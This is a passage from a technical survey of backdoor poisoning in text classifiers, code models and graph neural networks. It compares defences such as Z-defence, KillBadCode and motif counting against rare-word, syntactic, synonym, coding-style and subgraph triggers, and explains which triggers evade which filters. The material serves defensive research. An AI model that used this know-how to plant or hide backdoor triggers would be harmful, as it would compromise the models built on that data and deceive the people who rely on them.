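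| AG News, syntactic | 25.9 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

Counting single words found every inserted rare word in all four datasets, and in three of them it discarded no clean examples. It also caught about 99% of the syntactic poison in every dataset except AG News, where it missed a quarter and tree paths did better. Word counts can detect the syntactic trigger even though it has no fixed wording, because a subordinate clause usually opens with one of a few words, such as "if" or "when", and poisoning makes those words appear more often with the attacker's label.

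Word pairs worked poorly against rare-word triggers. With pairs as the feature, the attack still succeeded on every triggered SST-2 sentence, compared with 9.4% of them when the feature was single words. The attacker inserts the rare word at a random position, so its neighbours vary and no single pair occurs often. Pairs worked almost as well as single words against the fixed-sentence trigger, whose words always appear in the same order.

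Z-defence discards every example that has both a flagged feature and the label associated with it. If the flagged feature is a common word, it also discards many clean examples. This is probably why it lost a quarter of the clean SST-2 data under the fixed-sentence attack, where the inserted sentence, "I watched this movie", consists of words that film reviewers often use. On the other three datasets the inserted sentence was "no cross, no crown", and filtering by word counts removed between 0.3% and 5.5% of the clean data.

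By default, Z-defence filters by tree paths first and then by words. On SST-2, this left between 40,512 and 44,792 of the 67,349 training examples, depending on the attack. Training on the filtered data lowered the models' accuracy on clean text by less than 0.2 percentage points on average across the four datasets.

The combined filter reduced the success rate of the rare-word attack on SST-2 from 100% to 9.0%. A model trained on clean data mistakenly gives the attacker's label on 9.0% of the same inputs, so the filter had effectively removed the backdoor. The success rate of the syntactic attack fell from 95.9% to 29.7%, compared with 16.9% for a clean model.

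On AG News, however, the combined filter caught 92.8% of the syntactic poison, and the roughly 1,600 poisoned sentences it missed were still enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time. On QNLI, the filter missed only 0.5% of the syntactic poison, about 100 sentences. The attack then succeeded 19.1% of the time on the language model BERT, but 60.3% of the time on RoBERTa, a later model of similar size trained on data filtered in the same way. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that filtering has removed a backdoor.

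### Fewer poisoned examples

Attackers often need to poison far less than 20% of the training data. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested an attack that uses a writing style as the trigger. It succeeded almost every time on IMDB film reviews with 1% or 2% of the data poisoned, but only about 60% of the time on a hate-speech dataset with 10% poisoned.

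He and colleagues repeated the syntactic attack at 1% and filtered the data with word counts alone. On QNLI, the filter missed 0.4% of the poison and cut the attack's success from 87.1% to 4.4%. Two other methods, which look for outliers inside a trained model, missed 99.3% and 71.8%. The filter did worse on SST-2, where it missed 17.1% of the poison and the attack still succeeded 38.2% of the time, about half its rate without a defence. On both datasets, the filter discarded about a fifth of the clean examples. The paper also reports tests at 5% and 10%, but lists the same error rates for both datasets at each level, which may be a copying mistake.

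Low rates probably cause trouble because they limit the trigger's z. One per cent of SST-2 is 673 examples. If they all contain the trigger and have a label that covers half the dataset, the trigger's z is about 26, the same as for "dull" in the example above. A cut-off low enough to flag the trigger would also flag strongly negative words. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant backdoors in some code models, and with that number z cannot exceed 4.5.

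### Comparison with the support gap

Unlike a support gap, a label z-score requires labels but no reference data. He et al. did not measure support gaps, so the comparison here is a calculation based on the 50,000 training reviews and 10,000 reference reviews from the earlier example.

Suppose an attacker puts the invented word "quorvle" into 500 training reviews and labels them all negative. If the reference reviews come from the same poisoned collection, the word's support gap is about zero, but its label z-score is about 22.

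Now suppose the reference data are clean, and the attacker wants "quorvle" to reverse the model's prediction. Half of the 500 poisoned reviews are positive but labeled negative, and the other half are negative but labeled positive. Both labels are equally common among reviews with the word, so its label z-score is zero. But the support gap is one percentage point, which the exact test easily flags.

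The two measures also produce different false alarms. "Dull" has a high label z-score but should be equally common in training and reference reviews. "Streaming" may be more common in one year than another without being more negative. A defender could reduce false alarms by flagging only patterns that stand out on both measures, but an attacker would then need to evade only one.

Words and tree paths do not directly describe an input's writing style or length, so either measure could miss a trigger based on these. He and colleagues did not test style triggers, and they expect that defenders will have to add features as attackers invent new triggers.

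### Naming the trigger by its most common template

Counting can also identify a trigger after another method has found suspicious sentences. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a possibly backdoored model to test the sentences it receives. For each sentence, the method keeps the words most likely to carry a trigger: rare words, punctuation, and grammatical words such as "if" and "the". It replaces the rest with words that the model associates with a different label. The method flags the sentence if the model still gives its original answer with more than 90% confidence in at least nine of ten such trials.

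In one example, a backdoored model classified the sentence "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" as positive. It gave the same label after the substitution changed the sentence to "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain", so the label evidently came from the unchanged template.

To find the trigger, Xinglin Li and colleagues take the flagged sentences that received the most common label, parse them, and pick the most frequent template. They tried five trigger templates on each of three datasets, with 10% or 20% of the training data poisoned, and identified the right template in all 15 cases. They write that the trigger's share of the flagged sentences was above 90% in most cases, but by their figures it was above 90% in only six and ranged from 68% to 95%. The second most common template was below 10% in 12 cases. In the closest case, the trigger had 68% and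 the runner-up 25%.

The lead was this large partly because the test data contained as many poisoned sentences as clean ones. On film reviews with the first template, the method caught 94% of the poisoned sentences and, judging by its reported precision, wrongly flagged about 14% of the clean ones. If only 100 of 10,000 incoming sentences were poisoned, it would flag about 94 of those and nearly 1,400 clean ones. The most common template among the flagged sentences could then be one that is common in English. A support ratio, which divides each template's share of the flagged sentences by its share of ordinary text, would correct for this.

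The method also depends on the trigger being among the words it keeps. It did poorly against BITE, an attack that adds a varying set of words already associated with the target label. On film reviews, it caught only 14% of the poisoned inputs, although the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Z-defence remains strong against inserted text but has a serious weakness against subtler changes. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared it with newer methods on a larger model, RoBERTa-large. Two of them had also worked on Z-defence. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded after Z-defence had filtered the training data, 20% of which was poisoned. Without a defence, every rate was at least 96%.

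| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI (sentence pairs) | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 4.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 1.8% | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Syntactic | 35.7% | 50.6% | 100.0% |
| Synonym substitution | 97.3% | 92.2% | 97.9% |

The synonym attack replaces words in a sentence with others of similar meaning, and the attacker's software learns which combinations to use. No single word has to appear in every poisoned sentence, so the counts may spread over many words without any one standing out.

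Weijun Li and colleagues propose combining parts of two models, in the hope that a backdoor in one will not survive. When they combined a backdoored model with a clean one, the synonym attack succeeded 39.0% of the time on SST-2 and 15.7% on AG News, far less often than after Z-defence. Their method was weaker than Z-defence against rare words, where the attack succeeded 12.2% of the time on SST-2 and 46.4% on AG News. Z-defence needs the training data and their method needs a second model, so the two suit different situations. The researchers also tested their own method with 10% and 1% of the data poisoned, but not Z-defence, so the comparison does not show how well word counts work against synonyms at low poisoning rates.

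Later work has largely moved from counting words to examining models. *SEEP* (2024), which uses a model's behaviour during training to find poisoned data, was still compared with Z-defence, among other methods. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) used *SEEP* as the typical text defence for comparison. Its text experiments poisoned 5% of the data with the rare word "cf", a trigger that Z-defence had found without error when 20% of the data was poisoned.

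In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) filter training data for question-answering language models. They calculate how each training example would change part of the model's weights and flag examples whose effect is spread unusually evenly over many directions. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter caught all the poisoned examples in 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and none of the backdoors worked afterwards. They report that it works at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

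In one test with rare-word triggers, the filter's reported scores imply that about 44% of the examples it flagged were clean. The filter also takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with seven billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with a word count, although some of their triggers were the same rare strings that Z-defence finds easily. A defender could look for a support gap without labels, but Z-defence would need some adaptation because the answers are free text and have no fixed labels. A defender could, for instance, use the presence of a web link as the label, since the attacks made the model add one to its answers.

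*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets of captioned images, still counts how often stretches of text recur, because a repeated phrase can link images that otherwise have little in common. It combines this count with a comparison of each example's neighbours among the images and among the texts.

The standard filters that developers use to clean large text collections are no substitute for such a count. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran reviews with a rare-word trigger through three published cleaning pipelines, and the poisoned reviews survived exactly as often as the clean versions. A series of individual filters removed 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones. The entire difference came from a filter that measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, which the published pipelines leave out.

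## Source code: rare ways of writing the same program

Most of the triggers in the text experiments were words or sentences that the attacker added. In program code, an attacker can also make a trigger without adding anything, because there are often several ways to write the same instruction. In C, for instance, `i++`, `++i`, `i += 1` and `i = i + 1` all increase `i` by one. An attacker can turn an unusual form into a trigger by using it throughout the poisoned examples, and the programs still run exactly as before.

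Ye and colleagues list 25 such patterns for C, C++ and Java, in nine groups. One group covers names, such as loop counters called o, p and q instead of i, j and k. Others cover where variables get their first values and what kind of loop the programmer chose. Earlier attacks on code models mostly added an odd fragment to a variable name or inserted dead code (code that never runs), such as a command to print an error if 1 is less than 0. Developers can remove those triggers by renaming all variables systematically and deleting unreachable code, but neither step changes a "while" loop.

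### Counting a way of writing

Ye and colleagues define pattern prevalence as the fraction of examples in a clean dataset that contain a pattern, which is the support rate in clean data, or c in the earlier formulas. Their program parses each example into a syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of the code, and counts the example once if the pattern occurs anywhere in the tree. A plain text search for "while" loops would be less reliable because the word also appears in comments and in "do-while" loops, which are a separate pattern on the list.

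They counted the patterns separately for each language in The Stack, a public collection of several terabytes of code. In C, 88.43% of examples declare a variable in one statement and give it a first value in another, while 49.98% do both in a single statement. The rates add up to more than 100% because many examples contain both forms. A standard "for" loop appears in 27.92% of examples, and a rearranged version that sets the starting value before the loop and moves the stopping condition inside it appears in 1.71%. The statement `i += 1` appears in 0.44%.

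Since the count records only whether a pattern is present, longer examples are more likely to contain it. A defender should therefore compare functions with functions and files with files, or differences in length alone will create gaps between the training and test frequencies.

Ye and colleagues treat a pattern as rare if its prevalence is below 10% and consider patterns above 20% too common to make good triggers. They chose these limits after seeing how the rates in C clustered.

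### Does rarity make a better trigger?

Ye and colleagues tested the limits directly on only two patterns, both concerning underscores in names. They used CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and Devign, a dataset of C functions labelled as defective or not. The attack succeeded less often as the pattern became more common in clean data, and the average success rate fell below 50% when prevalence reached 60%. This supports the general trend but provides little evidence on whether 10% and 20% are the right limits.

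A rarer pattern is not always a better trigger. With 1% of Devign poisoned, names that start with an underscore (prevalence 1.48%) succeeded as a trigger 97.34% of the time, but `i += 1` succeeded only 25% of the time despite being rarer. In clone detection, where a model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the underscore trigger succeeded only 2.05% of the time.

Rarity alone is evidently not enough, so Ye and colleagues add a second criterion, trigger sensitivity, which is how much the model's error on poisoned examples falls over the first few rounds of training. Its correlation with attack success was 0.84 for clone detection and 0.79 for defect detection. An attacker can measure it on a trial model, but it is little help to a defender who wants to screen the data before training.

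The attack on CodeBERT used triggers chosen by both criteria. With 5% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 93.17% of the time in defect detection, 96.24% in translation between Java and C#, 98.86% in clone detection and 99.68% in code repair. With 1% poisoned, the success rates ranged from 70.46% to 97.65%.

Common patterns can also work as triggers if the attacker controls the whole training process. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses popular Python formatting styles. The attacker trains a model on thousands of specially made examples and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The model then writes insecure code when a developer's file follows the chosen style, up to 95% of the time for one type of weakness. A defender who downloads such a model doesn't have the training data, so they can't compare how often the style occurs in training and test data.

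### Existing defences and normalisation

Ye and colleagues tested four defences that look for examples with unusual representations inside a model. With 10% of the data poisoned, the defences caught an average of 18.39% of the style-poisoned examples on the model CodeT5 and 21.14% on the larger StarCoder. They caught an average of between 52% and 66% for three attacks that alter names or insert dead code. On StarCoder, two of the four defences flagged a smaller share of the style-poisoned examples than of the clean ones.

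Better settings might improve these results. Spectral signature, one of the four defences, flags examples that stand out along the main directions in which a model's representations vary. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found that its usual settings were not the best in two-thirds of their attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attack still succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. They did not test style triggers.

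People also had trouble spotting style-poisoned examples. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten participants with computer science backgrounds to find poisoned examples, and decided each case by majority vote. The groups found 42% and 50% of the style-poisoned examples, compared with 92% and 100% of those with dead code. Reading the examples behind a large support gap is therefore a weaker check for style triggers than for inserted ones.

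Another possible defence is normalisation, which rewrites all the code in a standard style before training. It works well if the defender picks the right group of patterns. When the trigger was the rearranged "for" loop and 5% of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 89.09% of the time without a defence. Converting all "for" loops to a third form reduced this to 7.15%, but standardising a different group of patterns left it at 88.95%. A support gap could show the defender which group to rewrite.

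Imposing the trigger itself on all the code raised the success rate to 99.23%. This is surprising because a pattern that appears in every example can't help the model predict the label. The result also conflicts with the finding that common patterns make poor triggers.

A defender who doesn't know which patterns to standardise can ask a language model to rewrite all the code. Ye and colleagues tested ten models, which removed between 48.17% and 76.67% of the style triggers and between 78% and 100% of the triggers in the other three attacks. They consider this approach too slow and expensive for datasets with millions of examples.

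### How wide a gap does a rare pattern leave?

The attacker wants a rare pattern because a model learns it more easily, but rarity also widens the support gap. If a pattern occurs in 0.5% of clean examples and the attacker adds it to 5% of the training set, its training rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 5.475%, about 11 times its natural rate. The table applies the same formula to the prevalence figures for C, so its last three columns are calculated rather than measured.

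| Pattern in C | Natural rate | Training rate after 5% poisoning | Support gap (percentage points) | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i += 1` | 0.44% | 5.42% | 4.98 | 12 |
| Rearranged "for" loop | 1.71% | 6.62% | 4.91 | 3.9 |
| Any pattern at the 10% limit | 10% | 14.5% | 4.50 | 1.5 |
| Standard "for" loop | 27.92% | 31.5% | 3.60 | 1.1 |
| Declaration and first value in separate statements | 88.43% | 89.0% | 0.58 | 1.01 |

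Devign has 21,854 functions for training and 2,732 for testing. If the test functions are clean and serve as the reference data, the expected z-score of the 0.5% pattern is about 11 when 5% of the training set is poisoned and 4.2 when 1% is poisoned. The most common pattern in the table has an expected z-score of only 0.9 at 5% poisoning, so counting would not detect it.

The list of patterns is also short enough to test every pair. Ye and colleagues found that combining two patterns usually made a stronger trigger at 1% poisoning, but 25 patterns form only 300 pairs, compared with billions of possible word combinations. Testing all 25 patterns and 300 pairs requires a z-score of about 3.6, compared with 4.9 for 100,000 patterns. However, an attacker could use a construction that isn't on the list, and Ye and colleagues mention several, including language features that programmers seldom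 use.

A better pattern test can also reveal some common triggers. The attack converts every construction of the chosen type in a poisoned example, leaving none in the usual form. Almost half of C examples contain the combined form of declaration, so at most 50.02% can use only the separate form. A test for examples that use only the separate form would therefore give a gap of at least about 2.5 points, instead of 0.58.

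Ye and colleagues recommend building "stylistic baselines" for training data and looking for deviations from them, which amounts to measuring support gaps, but they did not test this. The closest experiment is in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its method, KillBadCode, also compares suspect code with clean code, but it scores how unexpected each token is. It trains a simple model on a few clean examples to predict each token from the three before it. It then deletes the tokens of each suspect example one at a time and records how much more predictable the remaining code becomes under the model.

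KillBadCode adds up these improvements for each token across the whole dataset and discards every example that contains one of the highest-scoring tokens. Adding them up is essential because a single example can be misleading. In one, the harmless token "hex" looked more suspicious than the trigger "rb", but "rb" had by far the higher total. A token's total depends on both how often it occurs in the suspect data and how unexpected it is, so the score resembles a support count weighted by surprise.

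In 20 combinations of attack and task with 1% of the data poisoned, KillBadCode found every poisoned example and wrongly discarded 8.3% of the clean ones on average. In one comparison, its simple model wrongly flagged 3.81% of clean examples, while CodeLlama, a large language model for code, flagged 92.87%.

Sun and colleagues tested altered names and dead code as triggers, but not style triggers. Their method may be less suited to a trigger such as a "while" loop, in which every token is ordinary. It also selects a fixed number of tokens whether or not the data contain poison, whereas a test of support gaps doesn't have to flag anything.

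*DeCoMa* (2025) looks for watermarks, which are trigger-like patterns that a dataset's owner plants to prove later that someone trained a model on it. The method needs no clean code. It reduces code to standard templates and searches for pairs of elements that occur together unusually often, so it is closer to a label-conditioned count than to a support gap. It achieved 100% recall in 14 scenarios and remained effective when only 0.1% of examples contained the watermark.

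### Twenty poisoned examples

The wide gaps in the table depend on the attacker poisoning 5% of the data, but a rare trigger may let the attacker use fewer copies.

Wang and colleagues found a modest correlation between rarity and success for 96 tokens. They also tried six tokens that never occurred in the clean training data, including Greek letters and emojis. They used each of the six in three models, with ten poisoned examples among 10,000. The attack succeeded more often than the average for the other tokens in 17 of the 18 trials, and no clean input set off the backdoor in 16 of the 18.

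With 20 poisoned examples in the full training set of 454,451, the fixed line of dead code rarely worked. A varied version, which used either "if" or "while", a random number from 0 to 100 and one of four messages, did better on CodeT5, where it succeeded 14.1% of the time, but it succeeded only 0.16% of the time on CodeT5+. So 20 examples can be enough for a backdoor, but in these tests it was unreliable.

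Twenty examples add at most 0.0044 percentage points to a pattern's support rate. A style pattern with a natural rate of 0.44% would already occur in about 2,000 of the 454,451 training examples. That number typically varies by about 45 by chance, so 20 extra copies would not stand out no matter how much reference data was available. A count could detect them if the pattern never occurred naturally, but the reference set would need to be about as large as the training set, as in the worked example.

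The defender would also need to test for the right pattern. The varied trigger has 808 possible versions, so a search for repeated lines would find most of them only once. A test for any condition that checks whether a fixed, non-negative number is less than zero would find all 20.

Spectral signature did no better at these poisoning rates. Wang and colleagues applied it to one dataset with 8 poisoned examples among 10,000 and another with 20 among 300,000, and it found none of them. The test was demanding because the method flagged only 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned, or 12 in the first dataset and 30 in the second.

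The success of these small attacks depends heavily on the batch size used in training. In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 1, so the model updated its weights after every example, and each poisoned example produced its own update. In larger batches, clean examples dilute the effect of a poisoned one. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, average attack success fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32.

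It is also unclear whether so few examples would suffice for a style trigger. Ye and colleagues poisoned at least 1% of the data (about 219 functions in Devign). Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, reached 70.7% success in defect detection with 0.1% of the data poisoned, using dead code and carefully selected examples. However, a clean model gave the attacker's answer on 56.7% of the same inputs, so the poisoning added only 14 percentage points.

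### Choosing the reference code

At higher doses, the main difficulty is that clean code also varies between collections. A five-point gap is far larger than chance would produce, but two collections of clean code can easily differ by that much.

The programming language makes a large difference. Separate declaration and first value, the pattern found in 88.43% of C examples, was also one of the triggers that Ye and colleagues chose for clone detection, where it succeeded every time at 1% poisoning. By their own rule, its prevalence in the relevant language should have been below 10%. (The clone detection dataset is in Java, although they label it C++ when listing the triggers.)

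Splitting the reference code by language, as they did, doesn't remove differences between projects. Devign, for example, comes from two projects, the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. Their programmers' habits would probably produce many gaps if a defender compared Devign with C code in general. Project rules can also produce gaps. Tran and colleagues reviewed the contribution rules of the 100 top Python repositories on GitHub and found that 68% of those they could assess required contributors to follow a coding style. Ye and colleagues chose triggers that automatic formatters don't change, so enforced formatting can create harmless gaps without removing the poison.

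Code also changes over time. Python added f-strings, a new way of inserting values into text, in 2016, so a reference set from before then would make every f-string look like a planted pattern. For code that has changed little, earlier trusted versions of the same projects may be the best reference, because they match the projects' coding style and may predate the attack. For newer code, the defender could base the shift tolerance on differences between trusted projects. If that tolerance is five percentage points, a rare pattern can go undetected even with 5% of the training data poisoned.

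### Triggers that nobody planted

A model trained on clean code can also have triggers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched such models for variable or function names that changed the models' answers. In defect detection, the names they found made UniXcoder reclassify 73.82% of defective functions as safe, compared with 9.94% for CodeT5. In summarization and repair tasks, success rates ranged from about 1% to 22%.

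Some of these triggers contain ordinary words. In a code search for "Read credentials from file", renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved insecure code from sixth place to second. The word "filename" appears in 3.66% of the Python functions in the dataset. Clean reference data from the same source should contain it about as often, so its support gap would be close to zero. So although screening the training data for gaps can find signs of poisoning, it cannot establish that the model has no triggers.

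Label-conditioned counts flag some of these words. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each token in the code was associated with particular words in its description, and treated scores above 3 as unusual. In clean data, "filename" scored 6.5 for the word "file", and "data" scored 17.8 for the word "data". A defender looking for poison would count both as false alarms, but an attacker could exploit such associations. Removing "filename" from a longer trigger made it noticeably less effective, although strongly associated words used alone were only slightly better triggers than random ones.

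Filters designed for planted triggers gave mixed results against natural ones. After filtering with KillBadCode, the average success rate of natural triggers in defect detection rose from 37.7% to 43.6% on CodeBERT and fell from 6.4% to 4.3% on CodeT5. Further training to make the models ignore the triggers worked better, reducing the average success rate in defect detection to about 3% across three models. However, this training only protects against triggers that the defender has already found.

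## Graphs: rare and common subgraphs as triggers

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. A syntax tree is one example, and a molecule is another, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Graph classification means predicting a label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. The usual model is a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node from its neighbours' descriptions, then combines the node descriptions into a description of the whole graph.

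The trigger in such a model is normally a subgraph, a small group of nodes connected in a particular way. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug-screening model that classifies a poisonous molecule as harmless if it contains a certain triangle. Most rings in drug molecules have five or six atoms, so a triangle would be unusual.

### Counting the graphs that contain a subgraph

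The pattern test for a subgraph returns 1 if the subgraph occurs anywhere in a graph, however many copies there are. *MIRAGE* (2013), which presents an algorithm for mining large collections of graphs, calls the set of graphs that contain a subgraph its "support-set" and the size of that set its "support". *Big Graph Mining* (2016) calls the support rate "relative support".

Counting a subgraph's occurrences can be slow because a program may have to try many ways of matching the subgraph's nodes to the graph's nodes. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Small subgraphs are manageable, since a graph with 39 nodes has only 82,251 sets of four. But a graph with 63 nodes has about 10 trillion sets of 13. Good programs can usually rule out most of these without checking them.

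The defender also doesn't know which subgraph to look for. There are only eight connected patterns with three or four nodes, but 11.7 million with ten and about 50 trillion with 13. In a molecule, each node has a type, such as carbon or oxygen, which multiplies these numbers.

Frequent-subgraph mining uses the same shortcut as searches for common item combinations in shopping baskets. Yan and Han's *gSpan* (2002) searches from small patterns to larger ones, and when a pattern falls below the minimum support, it skips all larger patterns that contain it. It also gives each pattern a standard code, so that it can detect a pattern it has already reached by another route.

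The shortcut works for counting graphs that contain a pattern, but not for counting copies of the pattern. In one of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, a path of three nodes occurs about 50 times in an average graph with the target label, while a four-node pattern that contains such a path occurs about 185 times. There are no separate graphs to count when mining a single large graph, so *Efficient Mining of Frequent Subgraphs with Two-Vertex Exploration* (2021) uses a measure of support that never increases as the pattern grows.

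A minimum support reduces computation, but it can also make the defender miss the trigger. If the minimum is 10% and the attacker has poisoned 5% of the graphs, the program discards a trigger that occurs only in the poisoned graphs, so the defender never compares its rates. Mining the reference data first would be worse, because the trigger may not occur there at all. The defender should mine the training data with a low minimum support, then count the surviving patterns in the reference data.

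With training and reference sets of equal size and 100,000 patterns, the exact test for the support gap can detect a pattern only if it occurs in at least 21 training graphs. A cut-off of 21 graphs would therefore lose nothing that the test could have found. In a training set of 1,000 graphs, this is 2.1%, which is lower than many mining programs would use by default but still high enough to miss a small attack.

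### Random subgraphs and the search for dense ones

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) presented the first backdoor attack on graph neural networks in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*. They used 658 graphs of Bitcoin transactions, 1,481 of Twitter users and their contacts, and 5,000 of scientific collaborations (COLLAB). To poison a graph, they replaced the connections among randomly chosen nodes with those of the trigger and changed the graph's label.

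They reasoned that the trigger should be unique among clean graphs so that the model can easily associate it with the target label. A subgraph with every node connected to every other would be distinctive, but a defender could search for it. So they generated random subgraphs, which by default had about 80% of the possible connections and a fifth as many nodes as an average graph.

With 5% of the training graphs poisoned, the attack succeeded on 78% of triggered Bitcoin graphs, 82% of Twitter graphs and 75% of COLLAB graphs. Part of this success came from the damage that inserting a subgraph does to a graph, since clean models gave the target label to 51%, 24% and 52% of the same triggered graphs. Poisoning therefore added 27, 58 and 23 percentage points.

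Two further experiments suggest that a distinctive trigger helps. Random subgraphs worked better as triggers than subgraphs from two methods designed to imitate natural networks. When Zhang and colleagues removed edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their density, the success rate dipped when the graphs were as dense as the trigger. A trigger does not have to be unique, however, since the Bitcoin trigger had only three nodes. Three connected nodes can form only a path or a triangle, and every connected graph with at least three nodes contains a three-node path.

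Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that looks for the densest group of nodes in each triggered graph. They gave the program the number of nodes in the trigger, which a real defender would not know. The group it found matched the trigger in 13% of Bitcoin graphs, 5% of Twitter graphs and 2% of COLLAB graphs. Removing the edges of the dense groups reduced the attack's success by only a few points but lowered accuracy on clean graphs by 11 to 17 points.

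This result is weak evidence about support counts, because the program examined each graph separately and real social networks also contain dense groups. A trigger that is not the densest part of any one graph can still stand out by recurring in many graphs. The Twitter training set has 987 graphs, about 49 of them poisoned, and the test set has 494. If the 13-node trigger never occurs naturally and is one of 100,000 patterns on the defender's list, 36 copies are enough for the exact test to flag it.

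Such a count would fail if the trigger varied. On the Twitter dataset, Zhang and colleagues generated a new random subgraph for every poisoned graph and every test graph, and the attack still succeeded 81% of the time. They suspect that the model treated the subgraphs alike because they were similar, and suggest that some may have had the same shape. But exact matches should be rare, because millions of shapes are possible with 13 nodes and that density. The model more likely learned something the subgraphs had in common, such as their density. A defender would then have to count groups of 13 nodes above a certain density instead of copies of one subgraph.

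### Motifs and their natural frequency

Zheng and colleagues studied the effect of frequency more directly. They used motifs, which are small subgraphs that recur in a type of network more often than expected by chance. In practice, though, they tried all eight connected patterns with three or four nodes. Their datasets covered proteins (PROTEINS), small molecules (AIDS and NCI1) and a social network of publications (DBLP_v1). They poisoned 10% of the training graphs.

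Zheng and colleagues concluded that a motif that is rare or absent in the data often makes a better trigger than one that is present. In NCI1, they found no triangles and none of the four-node patterns that contain a ring. These five missing motifs all succeeded more often as triggers than the three that did occur. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the missing motifs also have more edges on average, and the researchers recommend motifs with more edges, other things being equal.

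DBLP_v1 is a counterexample. With GCN, a standard graph neural network, the most successful trigger was a common motif, which succeeded 67.46% of the time. It occurred an average of 33.03 times in graphs with the target label and 9.34 times in other graphs. The motif was already associated with the label in clean data, so poisoning probably strengthened an association the model would have learned anyway. Prevalence is a similarly limited guide to good triggers in code, where some rare patterns also failed.

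These averages are counts of copies, not support rates. An average of 33 copies could mean 33 in every graph, or 330 in a tenth of them and none in the rest. If nearly every graph already contains the motif, adding more copies produces almost no support gap. A defender could instead test for graphs with unusually many copies, such as more than 60.

Counting would work well against triggers made from motifs that never occur naturally in NCI1. The training and test sets had about 3,080 and 820 graphs. With only eight patterns to test, the exact test would flag such a motif once it had 22 copies, and the attack inserted about 308. Zheng and colleagues tested a different defence, which removes the 10% of edges that connect the least similar nodes. It lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 4.17%.

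Choosing a good position for the motif made the attack stronger. The full method had an average success rate of 84.31% across four datasets and three types of model. It also needed little data, since motif counts from 5% of DBLP_v1 differed from those in the full dataset by at most 12%. A defender could likewise use a small clean sample to learn which motifs are common, but would need more data to measure how often rare ones occur.

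A backdoor trained with one motif can also be activated by a similar one. After poisoning the AIDS dataset with triangles, Zheng and colleagues achieved an attack success rate of 84.13% with triangles and 84.63% with a four-node loop. A defender who finds one suspicious shape should therefore also test the model with related shapes.

### How easily can a detector find a rare motif?

In *Stealthy Yet Effective* (NeurIPS, 2025), Wang, Sun and colleagues measured how well triggers worked and how easily a detector found them. They compared the least common motif in a dataset with the most common one, using four-node triggers and poisoning 5% of the training graphs. Their detector, SIGNET, learns what clean graphs look like and gives each new graph an anomaly score.

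The table shows their results with GCN. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by SIGNET's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows their own attack, DPSBA.

| Dataset | Rare motif | Common motif | DPSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 70.9% / 0.792 | 48.6% / 0.647 | 73.9% / 0.601 |
| AIDS | 92.7% / 0.997 | 56.1% / 0.894 | 94.8% / 0.727 |
| FRANKENSTEIN (chemical compounds) | 80.6% / 0.896 | 59.2% / 0.692 | 98.4% / 0.690 |
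| ENZYMES | 21.7% / 0.714 | 15.2% / 0.662 | 96.7% / 0.661 |

The rare motif was more successful and easier to detect than the common one on every dataset. The same was true with two other types of model. On AIDS, the gap in success widened when Xiaobao Wang and colleagues poisoned only graphs that already had the target label, so that every label remained correct. The success rate was then 84.37% for the rare motif and 1.80% for the common one. The detection AUROCs were 0.977 and 0.719, respectively.

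Some of the success rates may not be directly comparable. The rare motif's 92.69% on AIDS is identical to a figure that Zheng and colleagues reported for a randomly placed motif, and several results for other attacks also match theirs to two decimal places. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training graphs, twice the share that Xiaobao Wang and colleagues poisoned. If Xiaobao Wang and colleagues reused those figures, part of the rare motif's advantage comes from the higher poisoning rate. The comparison with correct labels, which has no counterpart in the earlier paper, points the same way.

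A support count would rank these triggers differently from SIGNET. In this study, AIDS has 1,000 training graphs and 1,000 test graphs. When testing eight motifs, eight copies of an otherwise absent motif are enough to flag it, well below the 50 graphs poisoned. If the common motif occurs in 99% of clean graphs, its expected support gap is 0.05 percentage points, too small for a count to detect with this many graphs. SIGNET still reached an AUROC of 0.894 for it. A common motif can be unusual in its position or its atoms, and a detector that examines the whole graph can pick this up.

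DPSBA tries to avoid choosing between rare and common motifs by fitting a trigger to each graph. A program learns to produce small subgraphs that make a stand-in for the target model misclassify the altered graphs. Two other models classify graphs as altered or clean, and the program also learns to make them err. The attack leaves labels unchanged and mainly alters graphs that are hard for the stand-in to classify.

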